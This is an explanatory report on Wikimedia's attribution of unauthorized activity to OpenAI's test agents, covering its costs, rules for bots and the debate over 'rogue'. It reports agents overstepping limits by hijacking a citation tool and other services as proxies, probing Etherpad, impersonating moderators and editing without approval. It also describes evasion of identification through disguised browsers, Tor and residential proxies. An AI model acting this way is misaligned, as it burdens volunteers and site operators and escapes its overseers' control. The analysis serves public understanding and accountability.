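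When Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, his English Wikipedia page had more than 2.8 million views in a day, and the servers handled the traffic. The agents' crawling also ran to millions of pages, but a crawler working through Wikidata may open millions of different pages. Hardly anyone reads Wikidata's many entries on things like individual academic papers, so they are seldom cached. The same is probably true of most of the 144 million files that Commons held in 2025.

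Crawlers also open pages that almost no reader would want. Wikidata runs on Wikibase, which has a page for every old version of an entry and can produce another for each comparison between versions. Semlab's *AI Scrapers vs Wikibase* calls the software "a sort of a sand trap" for programs that follow links blindly. By the end of September 2025, Semlab's small Wikibase site was getting about a million requests a day, or roughly 12 a second. The server slowed down and needed reboots.

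In 2025, Mueller and colleagues reported that bots accounted for about 35% of Wikimedia's page views but at least 65% of its most expensive traffic, the kind that reaches the core data centres. If both percentages cover the same kinds of request, a bot's page view was about 3.4 times as likely as a human's to be expensive (65/35 divided by 35/65). The percentages may not be fully comparable, because Petrillo and Müller say the 65% comes from bots "using all available access points", which would include APIs.

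The Foundation's best-known figure is a 50% rise in bandwidth since January 2024, which it mentioned again in the October statement. The original post applies this figure only to downloads of images, videos and other media, and attributes the growth largely to programs that collect images for training AI models. Bot Mutiny and the slides leave out the limit to media, so readers could easily think that all of Wikimedia's traffic had grown by half.

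That growth has left less spare capacity for busy days. After Carter's death, many people watched a 90-minute video of his 1980 debate with Ronald Reagan, and network traffic doubled. Some of Wikimedia's internet connections were full for about an hour, and pages loaded slowly for some users. The Foundation's staff thought their network should have coped with the surge, and blamed the higher baseline traffic.

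These figures cover all bots and date from more than a year before the October statement, so we can't tell from them how much OpenAI's agents added. An agent that looks up a fact for a task also uses the site differently from a program that copies every picture on Commons, even if both open uncached pages.

The newer figures measure other things. *New global API rate limits* (Tweed, March 2026) put the share of API requests from unidentified sources at around 33%. Some of those requests will have come from volunteers' own tools, so the figure does not measure AI traffic. In April, the Wikimedia Foundation (2026) wrote of "unprecedented increases in bot traffic". The increase is hard to measure because some bots pose as people. According to Heise's *Wikipedia*, when the Foundation re-evaluated its 2025 figures, it found that a massive number of bots had posed as people in May and June. The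 35% figure is older than that recount, and the true share may well be higher now.

The Signpost, the Wikipedia community's newspaper, reprinted the staff post, and HaeB, a member of its team, argued in a comment below it that some of the load may be Wikimedia's own fault. Anyone can download Wikipedia's text in bulk, which spares the servers millions of separate requests, but Commons had offered no bulk download of its media for over a decade. Birgit Mueller replied that companies also scrape material they could download in bulk, probably because they prefer tools that work on any website. Bulk downloads would do even less to reduce traffic from agents, since an agent that needs one population figure has no reason to download all of Wikidata.

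### How much traffic it was

Wikimedia's sites get about 25 billion page views a month, according to Petrillo and Müller. The Foundation said only that the agents had crawled "millions" of pages. If the number was 5 million, the share is easy to work out:

5 million ÷ 25 billion = 0.0002, or 0.02% of one month's page views

Wikimedia usually gets about 9,600 page views a second, so it reaches 5 million in less than nine minutes. Even 50 million pages would be 0.2% of a month's views.

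The figure of 25 billion page views a month seems reasonable. Subtracting the bots' 35% leaves about 16 billion. The Signpost (2026) reports a similar number: 177 billion page views after removing known bots, or about 15 billion a month if that total covers a year.

The figure for the APIs is much rougher. Anomie, another commenter on the staff post, wrote that Wikimedia's Action API, one of its main interfaces for programs, handles 10,000 requests a second. At that rate, it would handle 5 million requests in about eight minutes.

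So the agents probably made up a tiny part of Wikimedia's overall traffic, but they could still have caused trouble if they sent many requests at once. Five million requests spread over six months would average about one every three seconds, which nobody would notice. If they all came within an hour, the rate would be nearly 1,400 a second, or 14% of the Action API's usual load by Anomie's figure. The published accounts of the October statement don't include the period, the peak rate or a comparison with other traffic.

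It is also unclear whether "millions of pages" means different pages or includes repeat visits, like those to the Vanderbilt news page. Repeat visits to a Wikimedia page would usually put little load on Wikimedia's servers, because a cached copy could serve most of them.

The queries are the smallest of the three counts, but they may have used the most computing resources. If the agents had sent 300,000 queries over four days, the rate would have been less than one a second, but if each query took a minute, the database would have been running an average of more than 50 at once.

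The Query Service had a partial outage lasting almost four days, from 7 to 11 May 2026 (the Foundation's incident page is dated 13 May). At its worst, half of all outside requests timed out, according to Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill, and Wikipedia's Donors Are Paying* (2026), which summarises the Foundation's technical review. The Foundation said only that the agents' traffic "may have contributed", and the review attributes the outage to "aggressive web scrapers" without naming OpenAI. The engineers' notes, in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Investigate rdf-streaming-updater consumer failures in eqiad* (2026), don't name it either. The Reuters report in Business Standard therefore overstated Wikimedia's position when it cited Wikimedia as saying that the agents seemed to have triggered the disruption.

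### What it cost in time and money

Deckelmann wrote that the pressure on Wikimedia's infrastructure "adds costs for servers and humans", as Muncaster reports, and that the Foundation was already paying for the increased activity. She doesn't seem to have given a figure. Novaknown says in its headline that OpenAI's agents "ran up a bill" for Wikipedia's donors. But if their traffic came to a few minutes of Wikimedia's normal load, the extra server spending was probably small. Staff time probably cost more.

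The May outage gives some idea of how much of engineers' time a single scraper can take up. On Friday 8 May, engineers limited the traffic of the most aggressive scrapers, but the problems continued all weekend. They had chosen which scrapers to limit using a sample of one in every 128 requests to all Wikimedia projects. A program that sends one slow query a second would appear in that sample about 675 times a day, among more than six million other entries, so it would be easy to miss. On Monday, they went through the Query Service's own logs and found a scraper that the sample hadn't captured. After they blocked it, timeouts returned to their usual level.

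The notes don't identify that scraper's operator. If it was OpenAI, "may have contributed" is an understatement, and if it was somebody else, the agents may have made hardly any difference. The engineers blocked the scraper by recognising features of its requests, so the Foundation may still be able to compare those features with the traffic it now attributes to OpenAI.

Engineers had dealt with a similar overload six months earlier, in November 2025. They saw no "blatantly abusive traffic" with their usual tools and began searching the logs, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *WDQS high load/lag incident 2025-11-10* (2025). The service is also old and easily overloaded. Novaknown reports that it depends on Blazegraph, a database abandoned in 2018, and that scrapers took the service down completely in January 2026. A sturdier system might have handled the same traffic in May without an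 outage.

The Foundation plans to replace the software during its 2026–27 financial year. It also aims to halve the time that its site reliability engineers, who keep the websites running, spend fighting scrapers that year, according to *Demystifying the 2026–27 Annual Plan* (Datta, 2026). Datta doesn't say how many hours this work takes, but the target suggests that it takes a substantial amount of the engineers' time. Crawlers even visit the bug tracker and the code review site, which the engineers need for their own work.

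Investigating OpenAI's agents created extra work for Deckelmann's team, which had to review months of activity and decide which edits, Etherpad visits and requests belonged together. This takes skilled people, and the effort depends little on the amount of traffic, because a few hundred odd requests can take longer to explain than a million obvious ones.

When engineers have to act quickly, their restrictions also affect ordinary users. In January, an engineer hastily blocked traffic that lacked a usable user agent, the label that identifies a program. According to Novaknown, the block shut out someone whose program made two requests an hour. The limits imposed in May also affected legitimate users, and engineers later lifted those limits.

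Volunteers do much of the cleaning up. Novaknown quotes Deckelmann as saying that they are the first to meet AI agents and "clean up the mess left behind". Greig attributes this work to the Foundation's employees, apparently by mistake. A volunteer who undoes a suspicious edit usually checks what else the account has done. The sandbox edits probably took little of volunteers' time, since a program clears the shared sandboxes. Changes to a citation tool's settings are more work, because few volunteers know what those settings should be.

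Heavy traffic can also delay volunteers who never see an agent's edits. The Query Service uses its own copy of Wikidata, which needs regular updates. In May, the overloaded database rejected those updates, and six servers were returning data more than 20 hours old. A developer explains in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Pywikibot reports maxlag retry error* that when the copy stays more than about ten minutes behind for long enough, Wikidata starts to slow down the bots that volunteers use for routine editing. Another contributor to that discussion reported on 3 April that the delay had been extremely high for several days and that bots' requests were always failing. That was a month before the outage, and the cause may have been unrelated to AI agents.

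## How the activity was traced to OpenAI, and what OpenAI said

In its October statement, the Foundation confirmed "that we have discovered some activity by these 'rogue' OpenAI agents", according to the Reuters report in Business Standard. It was less definite when it described the edits, the Etherpad attempts and the traffic individually, saying only that it believed OpenAI had operated the agents.

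An agent can run on OpenAI's models without being "operated" by OpenAI, because customers can build their own agents on those models, and OpenAI might know nothing about what those agents do. To attribute a trace to OpenAI, the Foundation therefore had to show that an AI agent left it and that OpenAI, rather than a customer or another company, was running the agent.

Novaknown reports that the Foundation used its own investigation and research by METR, Transluce (a research lab) and "Ruby Hack". "Ruby Hack" seems to be the web address of a report on the RubyGems attack, not an organisation. Novaknown doesn't explain what the Foundation took from each.

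### The RubyGems packages

RubyGems distributes packages, bundles of code that programmers can add to their own software. In *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026) studied packages that AI agents had uploaded to RubyGems from 5 May. On 11 and 12 May alone, agents submitted more than 2,000 packages, and RubyGems stopped registering new users for four days.

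The researchers ran some of the packages through Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, and it rated them 100% AI-generated. They note that this is evidence that agents were involved, but it doesn't show that the agents were OpenAI's. They link the packages to OpenAI partly through names. Hundreds of packages had "oai" in their name, fifteen gave "oai" as their author, and one listed a contact address beginning with "openaixyz".

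Some of the names also seem to contain the time. Five that begin with "chatoaitest" end in ten-digit numbers. If these are Unix timestamps, which count the seconds since the start of 1970, all five fall within 33 seconds, shortly before 2:25 a.m. UTC on 12 May. The names also refer to five different systems for tracking changes to code, such as Git and Subversion, so an agent was probably trying one after another. A person would have needed a script to work that fast. Other names include the word "proxy", and the Foundation thinks the agents wanted to use its citation tool and Etherpad as proxies.

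Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, finds the agents' tasks more convincing evidence than the names. The packages fetched public documents from UK local government websites. The agents on DseWiki had looked for similar material using similar methods, including r.jina.ai, a service that fetches web pages. OpenAI had confirmed that the DseWiki agents were its own. In one package, an agent had left a comment describing its code as a "malicious crawler" for documents from Southwark, a London borough.

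Security companies had seen the packages in May and were puzzled, because nobody needs to attack a software library to get documents that are already public. The packages made more sense in September, once they could be compared with a confirmed case.

The researchers had only the public packages and what they were told by RubyGems and RubyDoc.info, a documentation site the agents also misused. They could not see the agents' reasoning, which OpenAI holds, so their attribution depends heavily on the resemblance to DseWiki. If the Foundation identified some of its visitors because they behaved like the agents on RubyGems, that attribution is two comparisons away from anything OpenAI has confirmed. It could still be right, but a mistake in the first comparison would carry over into the second.

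### Transluce and METR

Transluce's researchers found agents using other websites as proxies. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) describes their use of urlquery, a security service that opens a web address on request so that people can check a suspicious link without visiting it themselves. The paper reports about 30,000 scans, dated from November 2025 to September 2026, that may have come from agents.

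They sorted their evidence into higher and moderate confidence, and linked "at least some" of the activity to swarms that others had attributed to OpenAI, so other operators may also have been involved. They also traced agent activity back to at least 6 March, two months before the first packages on RubyGems. If some of that early activity was OpenAI's, a search of Wikimedia's records from May onward could have missed a good deal.

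*AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up published a week later, describes similar use of Arquivo.pt, a Portuguese web archive that saves pages on request. The Foundation could have learned from reports like these which techniques to look for in its own logs.

But agents from other companies may use the same techniques. In Transluce's *Incident Investigations*, a volunteer's entry of 14 October describes searches of historical newspapers through urlquery and lists the model and operator as unknown. Another entry from that day reports that MiniMax, GLM and Grok models, none of which are OpenAI's, tried to get past registration and bot checks at the US Environmental Protection Agency. Both entries came out after the October statement, so the Foundation could not have considered them. They weaken the argument that an agent must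 be OpenAI's because it bypasses a restriction.

The METR research was presumably its August report on the Hugging Face attack. In that case, the investigators knew the agents were OpenAI's because the company gave them its own records. But OpenAI limited the investigation to the week of the attack in July, according to a New York Times report that Januschewsky cites, and the company could redact any non-public information (METR, 2026). METR's report is good evidence of how OpenAI's agents behave, but it can hardly show who visited Wikimedia in May.

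### Network addresses and user agents

A website's owner can use a network (IP) address to identify the cloud company that hosts a server, such as Microsoft or Amazon, but not the customer who rented the server. The cloud company can look up the customer.

Nearly all the suspected agent edits on DseWiki came from Microsoft's cloud, but Von Arx and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, also found agents there using Tor and addresses from Amazon and DigitalOcean, another cloud company. A search limited to Microsoft's addresses would have missed those agents and picked up many unrelated programs. Asymmetric Security, a digital forensics company, found that agents had tried to route requests through third-party services, according to *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites* (Smalley, 2026). Requests routed this way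 show the third-party service's address.

An IP address that belongs to OpenAI itself is much better evidence. OpenAI publishes the address ranges of its official crawlers, so a website can check whether a visitor claiming to be one of them is genuine. However, some genuine visits happen because a ChatGPT user asked a question and are unrelated to OpenAI's tests.

User agents are easier to fake, since a program can put any text in the label it sends with a request. Anyone can use OpenAI's label, "ChatGPT-User", and an agent can easily leave it out. The agents on DseWiki installed Chromium, the open-source browser on which Google Chrome is based, and its requests normally look like those of a person using a browser. Bot Mutiny quotes Deckelmann's request that AI systems "operate in a way that non-profit website owners like us can easily identify", which is partly about this problem. A truthful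 label and a published list of addresses would have saved her team much of the work of tracing the activity.

### Names, tasks and timing

A name like "OpenAIResearcher" is weak evidence by itself of who ran an agent. The agents on DseWiki also impersonated the site's moderators, so they were willing to use false names. Models can also misidentify themselves by mistake. Some models from other companies have called themselves ChatGPT, probably because their training data included text written by ChatGPT.

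Still, an impostor would have had no obvious reason to put "oai" in the names of hundreds of throwaway packages in May, two months before the Hugging Face attack made people start looking for rogue OpenAI agents.

Signs that are weak separately can be strong together. Suppose OpenAI's agents make 1% of the automated edits on some wiki, all from Microsoft's cloud, and 10% of everyone else's automated edits come from there too. For every 100 edits, 1 of OpenAI's and 9.9 of other people's then come from Microsoft's cloud:

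1 ÷ (1 + 9.9) ≈ 9%

So an edit from Microsoft's cloud has only a 9% chance of being OpenAI's. Now suppose that half of OpenAI's edits come from accounts with "oai" in their name, and only one in a thousand of the others do:

0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.0099) ≈ 98%

These percentages are invented, and the calculation assumes that the two signs are unrelated among other people's edits. One person outside OpenAI could make that assumption false by renting a Microsoft server and naming all their accounts "oai".

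The text of an agent's task is usually better evidence than its name. Fortune reported that agents had left queries for FBI crime data in a log at Vanderbilt University, and the FBI's crime data site is also among the 55 websites on Asymmetric's list. A single match like this might be a coincidence, since many people want crime statistics. If the same very specific question appeared on several unrelated sites within a few days, it would most likely have come from the same set of tests.

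The test questions would be almost enough to identify OpenAI if it wrote them and kept them private, but any company could have been running them if they came from a public benchmark. The MiniMax, GLM and Grok models were running a public benchmark when they encountered the Environmental Protection Agency's checks.

Wikimedia may have more of this evidence than most websites. Its Etherpad held agents' notes about their tasks, and each query to the Wikidata Query Service is a precise question. The Foundation could have compared both with the tasks other investigators had published.

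Timing is useful mainly for ruling things out, or for confirming a match when both sides have exact records. Wikimedia has heavy automated traffic every month, so heavy traffic in a month when OpenAI's agents were active is little evidence that they caused it. If OpenAI's records showed an agent saving a particular edit at the same second the wiki recorded it, that would be strong evidence of a match.

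Websites can also trace visitors with canary tokens, unique pieces of text that a site shows to only one visitor. If the text later appears in a chatbot's answer, the chatbot's developer must have got it from that visitor, perhaps indirectly. *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (Seiden, Ren and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to AI scrapers. It would probably be less useful for tracing agents in a company's internal tests, because the public never sees their answers. A site also has to plant the tokens before the visitors arrive.

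### What the Foundation has disclosed

The Foundation's list of edits leads outsiders to the account names, text and times, but not to the network addresses.

There is nothing comparable for Etherpad or the automated traffic. The passages that Bot Mutiny quotes don't include a network address, a user agent or a line from the notes, and they don't explain how the Foundation separated OpenAI's requests from everyone else's. That is probably the hardest part of the attribution. Requests for a Wikidata entry look much the same whoever sends them, and with "millions" of requests to sort, the Foundation presumably used a general rule. Such a rule could have counted requests from other companies' programs as OpenAI's, or missed some of OpenAI's own.

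The Foundation may have had good reasons to keep quiet. It treats editors' addresses as private, and if it published the signs it had used, operators could remove them from their next agents.

Some of the evidence may also be gone, because the Foundation normally deletes or anonymises the personal data in its logs, including network addresses, within 90 days. If its team began work just after the RubyGems report of 11 September, the ordinary logs would have gone back only to mid-June. The Foundation may have kept records of the May outage for longer, because engineers were investigating it at the time. For other activity in the spring, it may have had to rely more on edits and other people's research, which might be one reason Deckelmann stressed that attribution was difficult.

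### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI did not answer Greig's request for comment on the day of the statement, but it did reply to Reuters. According to the report in Business Standard, OpenAI said it appreciated Wikimedia's "detailed findings" and was working with the organisation to analyse the activity. "We'll continue to share relevant information as that work progresses," said Drew Pusateri, a spokesperson.

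In this reply, OpenAI neither confirmed nor disputed that the agents were its own. It had been much more direct a month earlier, on 5 September, when it said that its agents had used wiki sites as improvised message boards, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026). But its officials had known about the German wiki for weeks by then and had had time to check, whereas they may have had only a few hours to check the Foundation's findings.

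OpenAI would probably have denied responsibility if it were sure the accusation was wrong, so the lack of a denial suggests that the attribution is right. This is only slight evidence, because OpenAI had reason to be careful either way. A nonprofit had already sued it over the Hugging Face attack, and senators from both parties had just suggested making AI companies liable for damage their agents cause.

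On the day the Foundation published its statement, Sam Altman told Politico that people should put up with "some bad things happening" in return for what the technology offers. Greig quotes this at the end of his article about Wikimedia but doesn't say that Altman was talking about Wikimedia.

In its own investigation, OpenAI had so far been unable to verify that its agents contributed to the outage, according to a report in The Verge that Januschewsky cites. This doesn't mean OpenAI had ruled it out. It may not have finished looking, or it may not have had enough detail from Wikimedia to find the right requests.

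Wikimedia's engineers blocked an unidentified scraper on 11 May, and the outage ended that day. Wikimedia and OpenAI should be able to work out whether the scraper was an OpenAI agent. If it was, its queries would have started to fail when it was blocked, and OpenAI's records should contain the error messages. If OpenAI's agents were querying Wikidata that day and their queries kept working, the scraper was probably somebody else's, though OpenAI's agents could still have added to the load.

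### Notices and the search of OpenAI's records

According to Novaknown, the Foundation found the activity through its own investigation and has not said whether OpenAI ever notified it. Januschewsky goes further and writes that OpenAI did not report the activity. OpenAI did not make the public announcement, but it could have notified the Foundation privately beforehand.

OpenAI said it had notified more than 100 organisations of "misaligned agent activity" by 26 September. Reasons for a notice include agents making a service less available. OpenAI can also send one when it cannot tell whether the data involved was public, which Novaknown calls "a low bar".

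By these criteria, OpenAI should have notified the Foundation if it knew that its agents had helped cause the outage. It probably did not know this in September, since it could not verify it even after the October statement. It is less clear whether the failed attempts on Etherpad or the edits to the citation tool met the criteria. Practice edits and ordinary page requests probably did not.

RubyGems may have had a similar experience. Kitts and colleagues reported that OpenAI had not told RubyGems who was behind the attack by the time they published. Willison thought that either OpenAI still couldn't find the attack in its own logs or it knew and chose not to tell RubyGems, and that both possibilities were bad. Wikimedia's case may have a more innocent explanation, since its incidents were smaller and a review that started with the worst ones might not have reached them.

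OpenAI had to find most of this activity afterwards. During the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack, it was not monitoring the models' chain of thought, the reasoning they write out as they work. Januschewsky reports OpenAI's estimate that such monitoring would have alerted its safety staff more than a day before the attack. Without it, the company has to search 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of stored records, at a cost of more than 500,000 US dollars a day.

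The best search terms for those records would be the addresses of Wikimedia's Etherpad and of the pages that hold the citation tool's settings, because few tasks give an agent any reason to visit them. Searching for "Wikipedia" would be much less useful, since agents that research questions on the web probably open it all the time, almost always harmlessly. OpenAI could therefore probably confirm or rule out fairly quickly that its agents left the traces on Etherpad and the settings pages. The automated requests would take longer, because somebody would have to match them by time and content against whatever logs Wikimedia still has.

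On 12 October, a week after the statement, Januschewsky wrote that OpenAI had still not confirmed the attribution. According to Forlini, by 16 October the company had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents. An entry for Wikimedia on that list would mean OpenAI had accepted responsibility for at least some of the activity.

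## Why Wikimedia called the activity unauthorized and "rogue"

"Unauthorized" and "rogue" could mean that the agents broke Wikimedia's rules, that they did something OpenAI never intended, or that they broke the law. One can happen without the others. A company that deliberately sends an unapproved bot to edit Wikipedia breaks the rules, even though the bot is doing what the company intended. An agent can also stray from its instructions and do something any visitor is allowed to do.

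The Foundation was clearest about Wikipedia's rules, which allow approved bots. It wrote in the October statement that "none of those approvals were sought in these incidents". It said nothing about OpenAI's intentions beyond repeating the company's admission that its agents had behaved "unpredictably". In the passages that Bot Mutiny quotes, the Foundation does not accuse anyone of breaking the law. The closest it comes is calling the edits to the citation tool "potentially malicious".

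### Rules for bots that edit

Volunteers make Wikipedia's editing rules. A Foundation spokesperson said in March that it "does not determine editorial policies and guidelines on Wikipedia", according to Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the ‘I’m Being Censored’ Playbook* (2026). So the Foundation's complaint that nobody sought approval refers to a breach of the volunteers' rules. The Foundation does set the rules for using its servers.

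The English-language Wikipedia has its own bot policy, as do other wikis. It is stricter with bots than with people because bots can edit much faster, their edits get less scrutiny, and a faulty bot can cause severe disruption. Under the policy as of May 2024, a bot needs approval for each task before it edits a page, uploads a file or creates an account. The operator describes the task on a public page, where other editors can comment. A member of the Bot Approvals Group, a panel of experienced volunteers, usually allows a short supervised trial before the group decides. The bot should have its own account, normally with a name ending in "Bot", and the account's page must say who runs it. Any administrator may block an unapproved bot without warning.

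An AI agent fits the policy's definition of a bot, which is roughly a program that needs no further human decisions once launched. But the policy suits simpler programs better. It requires an operator to state precisely what the bot will do, which is hard for an agent that chooses its own next step. It also sets a normal maximum of twenty edits a minute, which would hardly have restricted OpenAI's agents, since even in their busiest week on DseWiki they averaged little more than one edit a minute combined.

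Bots may edit without approval in two cases. Operators may test a bot if the test edits are very few, infrequent and restricted to test pages such as the sandbox. A bot may also edit its own or its operator's user pages, including practice pages there, as long as it isn't disruptive. There is no set limit on the number of these user-page edits.

Some of the edits in the Foundation's list, then, may not have needed approval. The policy allows an agent that registered an account to save the word "test" in that account's own sandbox. One or two such edits in the shared sandbox are probably allowed too, although the exemption seems meant for people developing a bot, and nobody at OpenAI is known to have been developing one for Wikipedia. Thousands of test edits in shared sandboxes would clearly need approval.

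The Foundation was right that nobody had asked for permission, but its wording makes the sandbox edits sound like a clearer breach than some of them may have been. Anyone with the list of edits could check this fairly easily, because a user page's title includes the account's name. If that name matches the account that saved the edit, the agent was editing in its own space.

### Rules for programs that read

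A program that only reads needs much less permission. A June 2025 version of the Wikimedia Foundation's API usage guidelines says that members of the Wikimedia community don't have to ask before using the APIs within the policy. An AI company's test agents may not count as members, but the guidelines don't set up an approval process for anyone else.

The main requirement is that programs identify themselves. Under the Foundation's user-agent policy, the label a program sends with each request should contain a distinctive name and a way to contact the operator, such as an email address. If a program causes trouble, staff can write to the operator before blocking it.

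The Wikimedia Foundation's robot policy repeats this requirement. It also recommends that operators consider whether a dump, a file that contains a wiki's content in bulk, would serve them better than live requests, but it doesn't ban live requests. The English Wikipedia's bot policy forbids bots to download "substantial portions" of the encyclopedia page by page. But OpenAI's agents mainly crawled Wikidata and Commons, where that policy doesn't apply. Even if it did, 5 million pages on Commons would cover at most about 3.5% of its 144 million files, and it's unclear whether that would count as substantial.

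For years, the Wikimedia Foundation hardly enforced the labelling rule. Its engineers wrote in *Block traffic from user-agents not honoring our policy* that they had "always been exceedingly liberal with this policy" but had decided that this was unsustainable. In August 2025, they began to slow down, and then block, programs that sent no label or only the default label of a common software library.

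On 29 August, a developer reported that the new block had broken part of a Wikimedia Commons phone app that relied on the Wikidata Query Service, and an engineer soon exempted the service from the block. The written policy still applied there, but the servers no longer enforced it, so agents could have sent unlabelled queries without being blocked while the exemption lasted. It may have lasted until January 2026, when an engineer blocked traffic without a usable label.

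A bigger gap is that the rule covers only requests "not coming from a browser", and an agent that operates Chromium, as the ones on DseWiki did, is using a browser. Another contributor to the engineers' discussion asked whether an app could still use a label modelled on a browser's, and was told it could. An agent could therefore crawl for weeks without technically violating the user-agent policy, though the robot policy, which requires bots to always identify themselves clearly, would still apply.

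Wikimedia's terms of use prohibit everyone from using automation on the sites in ways that disrupt the service or that the community hasn't approved. They also prohibit testing Wikimedia's systems for security flaws, except under conditions that include reporting any flaw found.

### How each action compares with the rules

In the table, "barred under conditions" means that the rules permit the action in some circumstances and forbid it in others.

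| Action | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Test edits in sandboxes | Barred under conditions | A few tests need no approval, and neither do harmless edits to a bot's own user pages. Large numbers on shared pages do. |
| Changes to the citation tool | Clearly barred | Automated changes to shared settings need approval, and no one would approve a hidden proxy. |
| Attempts to exploit Etherpad | Clearly barred | The terms of use prohibit attempts like these. |
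| Notes on Etherpad | Unclear | Anyone can create a pad, and the bot policy covers only wiki edits. |
| API requests | Barred under conditions | Programs may use the APIs if they identify themselves and respect the limits. |
| Crawling | Barred under conditions | Crawlers must identify themselves and avoid overloading the servers. |
| Queries to the Wikidata Query Service | Barred under conditions | The same rules apply, although the servers did not always enforce the labelling rule. |

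The conclusion about the citation tool assumes that the Foundation interpreted the edits correctly. The exemption for user pages wouldn't apply, even if some of the settings were on such pages, because it covers only edits that affect nothing else, and settings that make a server fetch pages for an agent affect the server.

The agents probably took the clearly barred actions least often. Whether the millions of requests were unauthorized depends almost entirely on how they were labeled, which none of the news reports describes. Deckelmann's complaint about identification suggests that many labels were missing or misleading.

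### Free content and limited servers

Someone defending OpenAI could say that "unauthorized" is a strange word for most of this activity. Wikipedia invites everyone to try out its sandbox. Wikidata publishes its facts under CC0, a legal tool for giving up copyright, so anyone may copy them for any purpose, including profit. By this argument, OpenAI's agents may copy them too.

This is true of the data, but CC0 only covers what people do with it once they have it. The Foundation has not promised to deliver the data from its own servers, at any speed, to every program that requests it. Under the Wikimedia Foundation's *Access policy* for an API that provides traffic statistics, the data is CC0, but anyone who uses the API agrees to the terms of use, and the Foundation may block unlabeled programs without notice. A company that downloads a dump of Wikidata every week can use all of it and put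 hardly any load on the live site. CC0 does not excuse a crawler that overloads the Query Service.

The sandbox argument has a similar weakness because the invitation is mainly for people, and volunteers have separate rules for programs. But those rules exempt light testing, so the argument holds for an agent that made one test edit and stopped.

An agent that asks the API for the population of Des Moines is using it as the Foundation intended, and calling that request unauthorized because it lacks an email address would be petty. The Foundation's objection makes sense only when it counts the requests together, which it can do if one company ran all the agents. A single operator that sends a million unlabeled requests has broken the Foundation's rules, even though the same requests would be acceptable from a thousand unrelated people who each looked up a thousand towns.

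### An agent with a known operator

Volunteers had already used the bot policy against an AI agent that edited as TomWikiAssist, which 404 Media reported on in March 2026. According to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, the agent used Anthropic's Claude model and OpenClaw, software that lets a model act on its own. Volunteers who check new articles recognised its text as AI-written and flagged it on 6 March. The agent replied that it was an AI and added a notice to its user page. An editor then blocked the account as an unapproved bot. In a later blog post, *The Interrogation* (TomWikiAssist, 2026), the agent accepted this part as "fair", since it hadn't applied for approval.

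Its operator, Bryan Jacobs, is chief technology officer of Covexent, which makes financial modelling software. He had told the agent to contribute to articles it found interesting, according to Malwarebytes' *Wikipedia’s AI agent row likely just the beginning of the bot-ocalypse* (2026). Jacobs told 404 Media that important material was missing from Wikipedia and that he thought the agent could do a decent job of adding it. An editor asked the agent whether Jacobs had told it to edit or it had decided to on its own. It answered that he had set a general direction, that it had picked the articles, and that he hadn't reviewed its edits before they went live.

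TomWikiAssist was therefore unauthorized, but it wasn't rogue in the sense of exceeding its operator's intent, because Jacobs wanted an agent that would write Wikipedia articles and it did. The quality of the articles made no difference to the block. An editor quoted in the bot policy compares approval to a driving licence, since driving without one can get you into trouble "even if your driving skills are fine".

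Some of OpenAI's agents kept notes about their tasks on Etherpad, a public website. This broke no obvious rule, but OpenAI probably didn't want them to do it.

Volunteers could deal with TomWikiAssist because it answered questions, but they still had to improvise. One of them posted a string of characters designed to trigger the safety features of Claude models. The agent stopped responding the first time, but a second attempt failed, and the volunteer found evidence that the agent's operator had changed the code between the two attempts. Such a string works, at best, on one company's models. On 19 March, editors reported another suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, which ignored warnings and used residential proxies to hide its origin, routing its traffic through people's home internet connections.

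Editors were already debating whether the old rules were good enough. Some argued that the ban on "bot-like editing" covered agents, while others pointed out that an agent can easily work at a human pace. On 20 March, after the block on TomWikiAssist, Wikipedia adopted a stricter guideline against AI-generated text in articles. More than 40 editors had taken part in the discussion, according to *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026). The guideline would do little about OpenAI's agents, which are not known to have written any article text on Wikimedia's sites.

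### What "rogue" means

The Foundation said it was "deeply concerned about the impact of 'rogue' AI agents on platforms like ours", according to Holt's *Wikimedia links OpenAI agents to an outage and unauthorized activity* (2026). The Foundation put "rogue" in quotation marks, while Muncaster's headline uses the word without them.

Whether the agents exceeded OpenAI's intentions probably depends on the action. If OpenAI gave them research tasks and access to the web, it must have expected them to read sites like Wikidata, and the volume of reading may be the only part it didn't intend. It is much less likely to have wanted them to change the settings of somebody else's citation tool. OpenAI described its agents' takeover of the German wiki as misalignment, but it hasn't said what it wanted the agents that visited Wikimedia to do.

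Most of the argument about the word "rogue" has been about the Hugging Face attack. Oli Buckley, a cybersecurity professor at Loughborough University, told Live Science that he was wary of the term because it might credit the models with motives they didn't have. In his view, people had set up a test that rewarded reaching an objective, relaxed some of the security controls, and underestimated the model. In *Going rogue*, Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, quotes Buckley and finds little to object to in this account of the facts, but he thinks it is deeply misleading to say that the models "didn't go rogue". He expects people to take it to mean that there is no need to worry, even though an AI can do enormous harm by pursuing exactly the goal it was given. He compares the attack to the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which an AI is so determined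 to make paperclips that it causes a catastrophe.

Häggström and Buckley mainly disagree about whether a rogue agent needs a goal of its own. If an agent tried to turn the citation tool into a proxy because it needed a document for a task from OpenAI, Häggström would call it rogue, but Buckley presumably would not.

Other critics dislike the word because it helps OpenAI. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who works at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, calls it a "convenient framing" that lets OpenAI avoid responsibility while making its models look powerful. A commentary in Fortune (2026) similarly objects that "escape" and "hallucinate" make a faulty product sound like a person. The Verge's *The rise of AI ‘civilizations’ and the fall of corporate responsibility* also describes how word choice can shift responsibility from a company to its AI.

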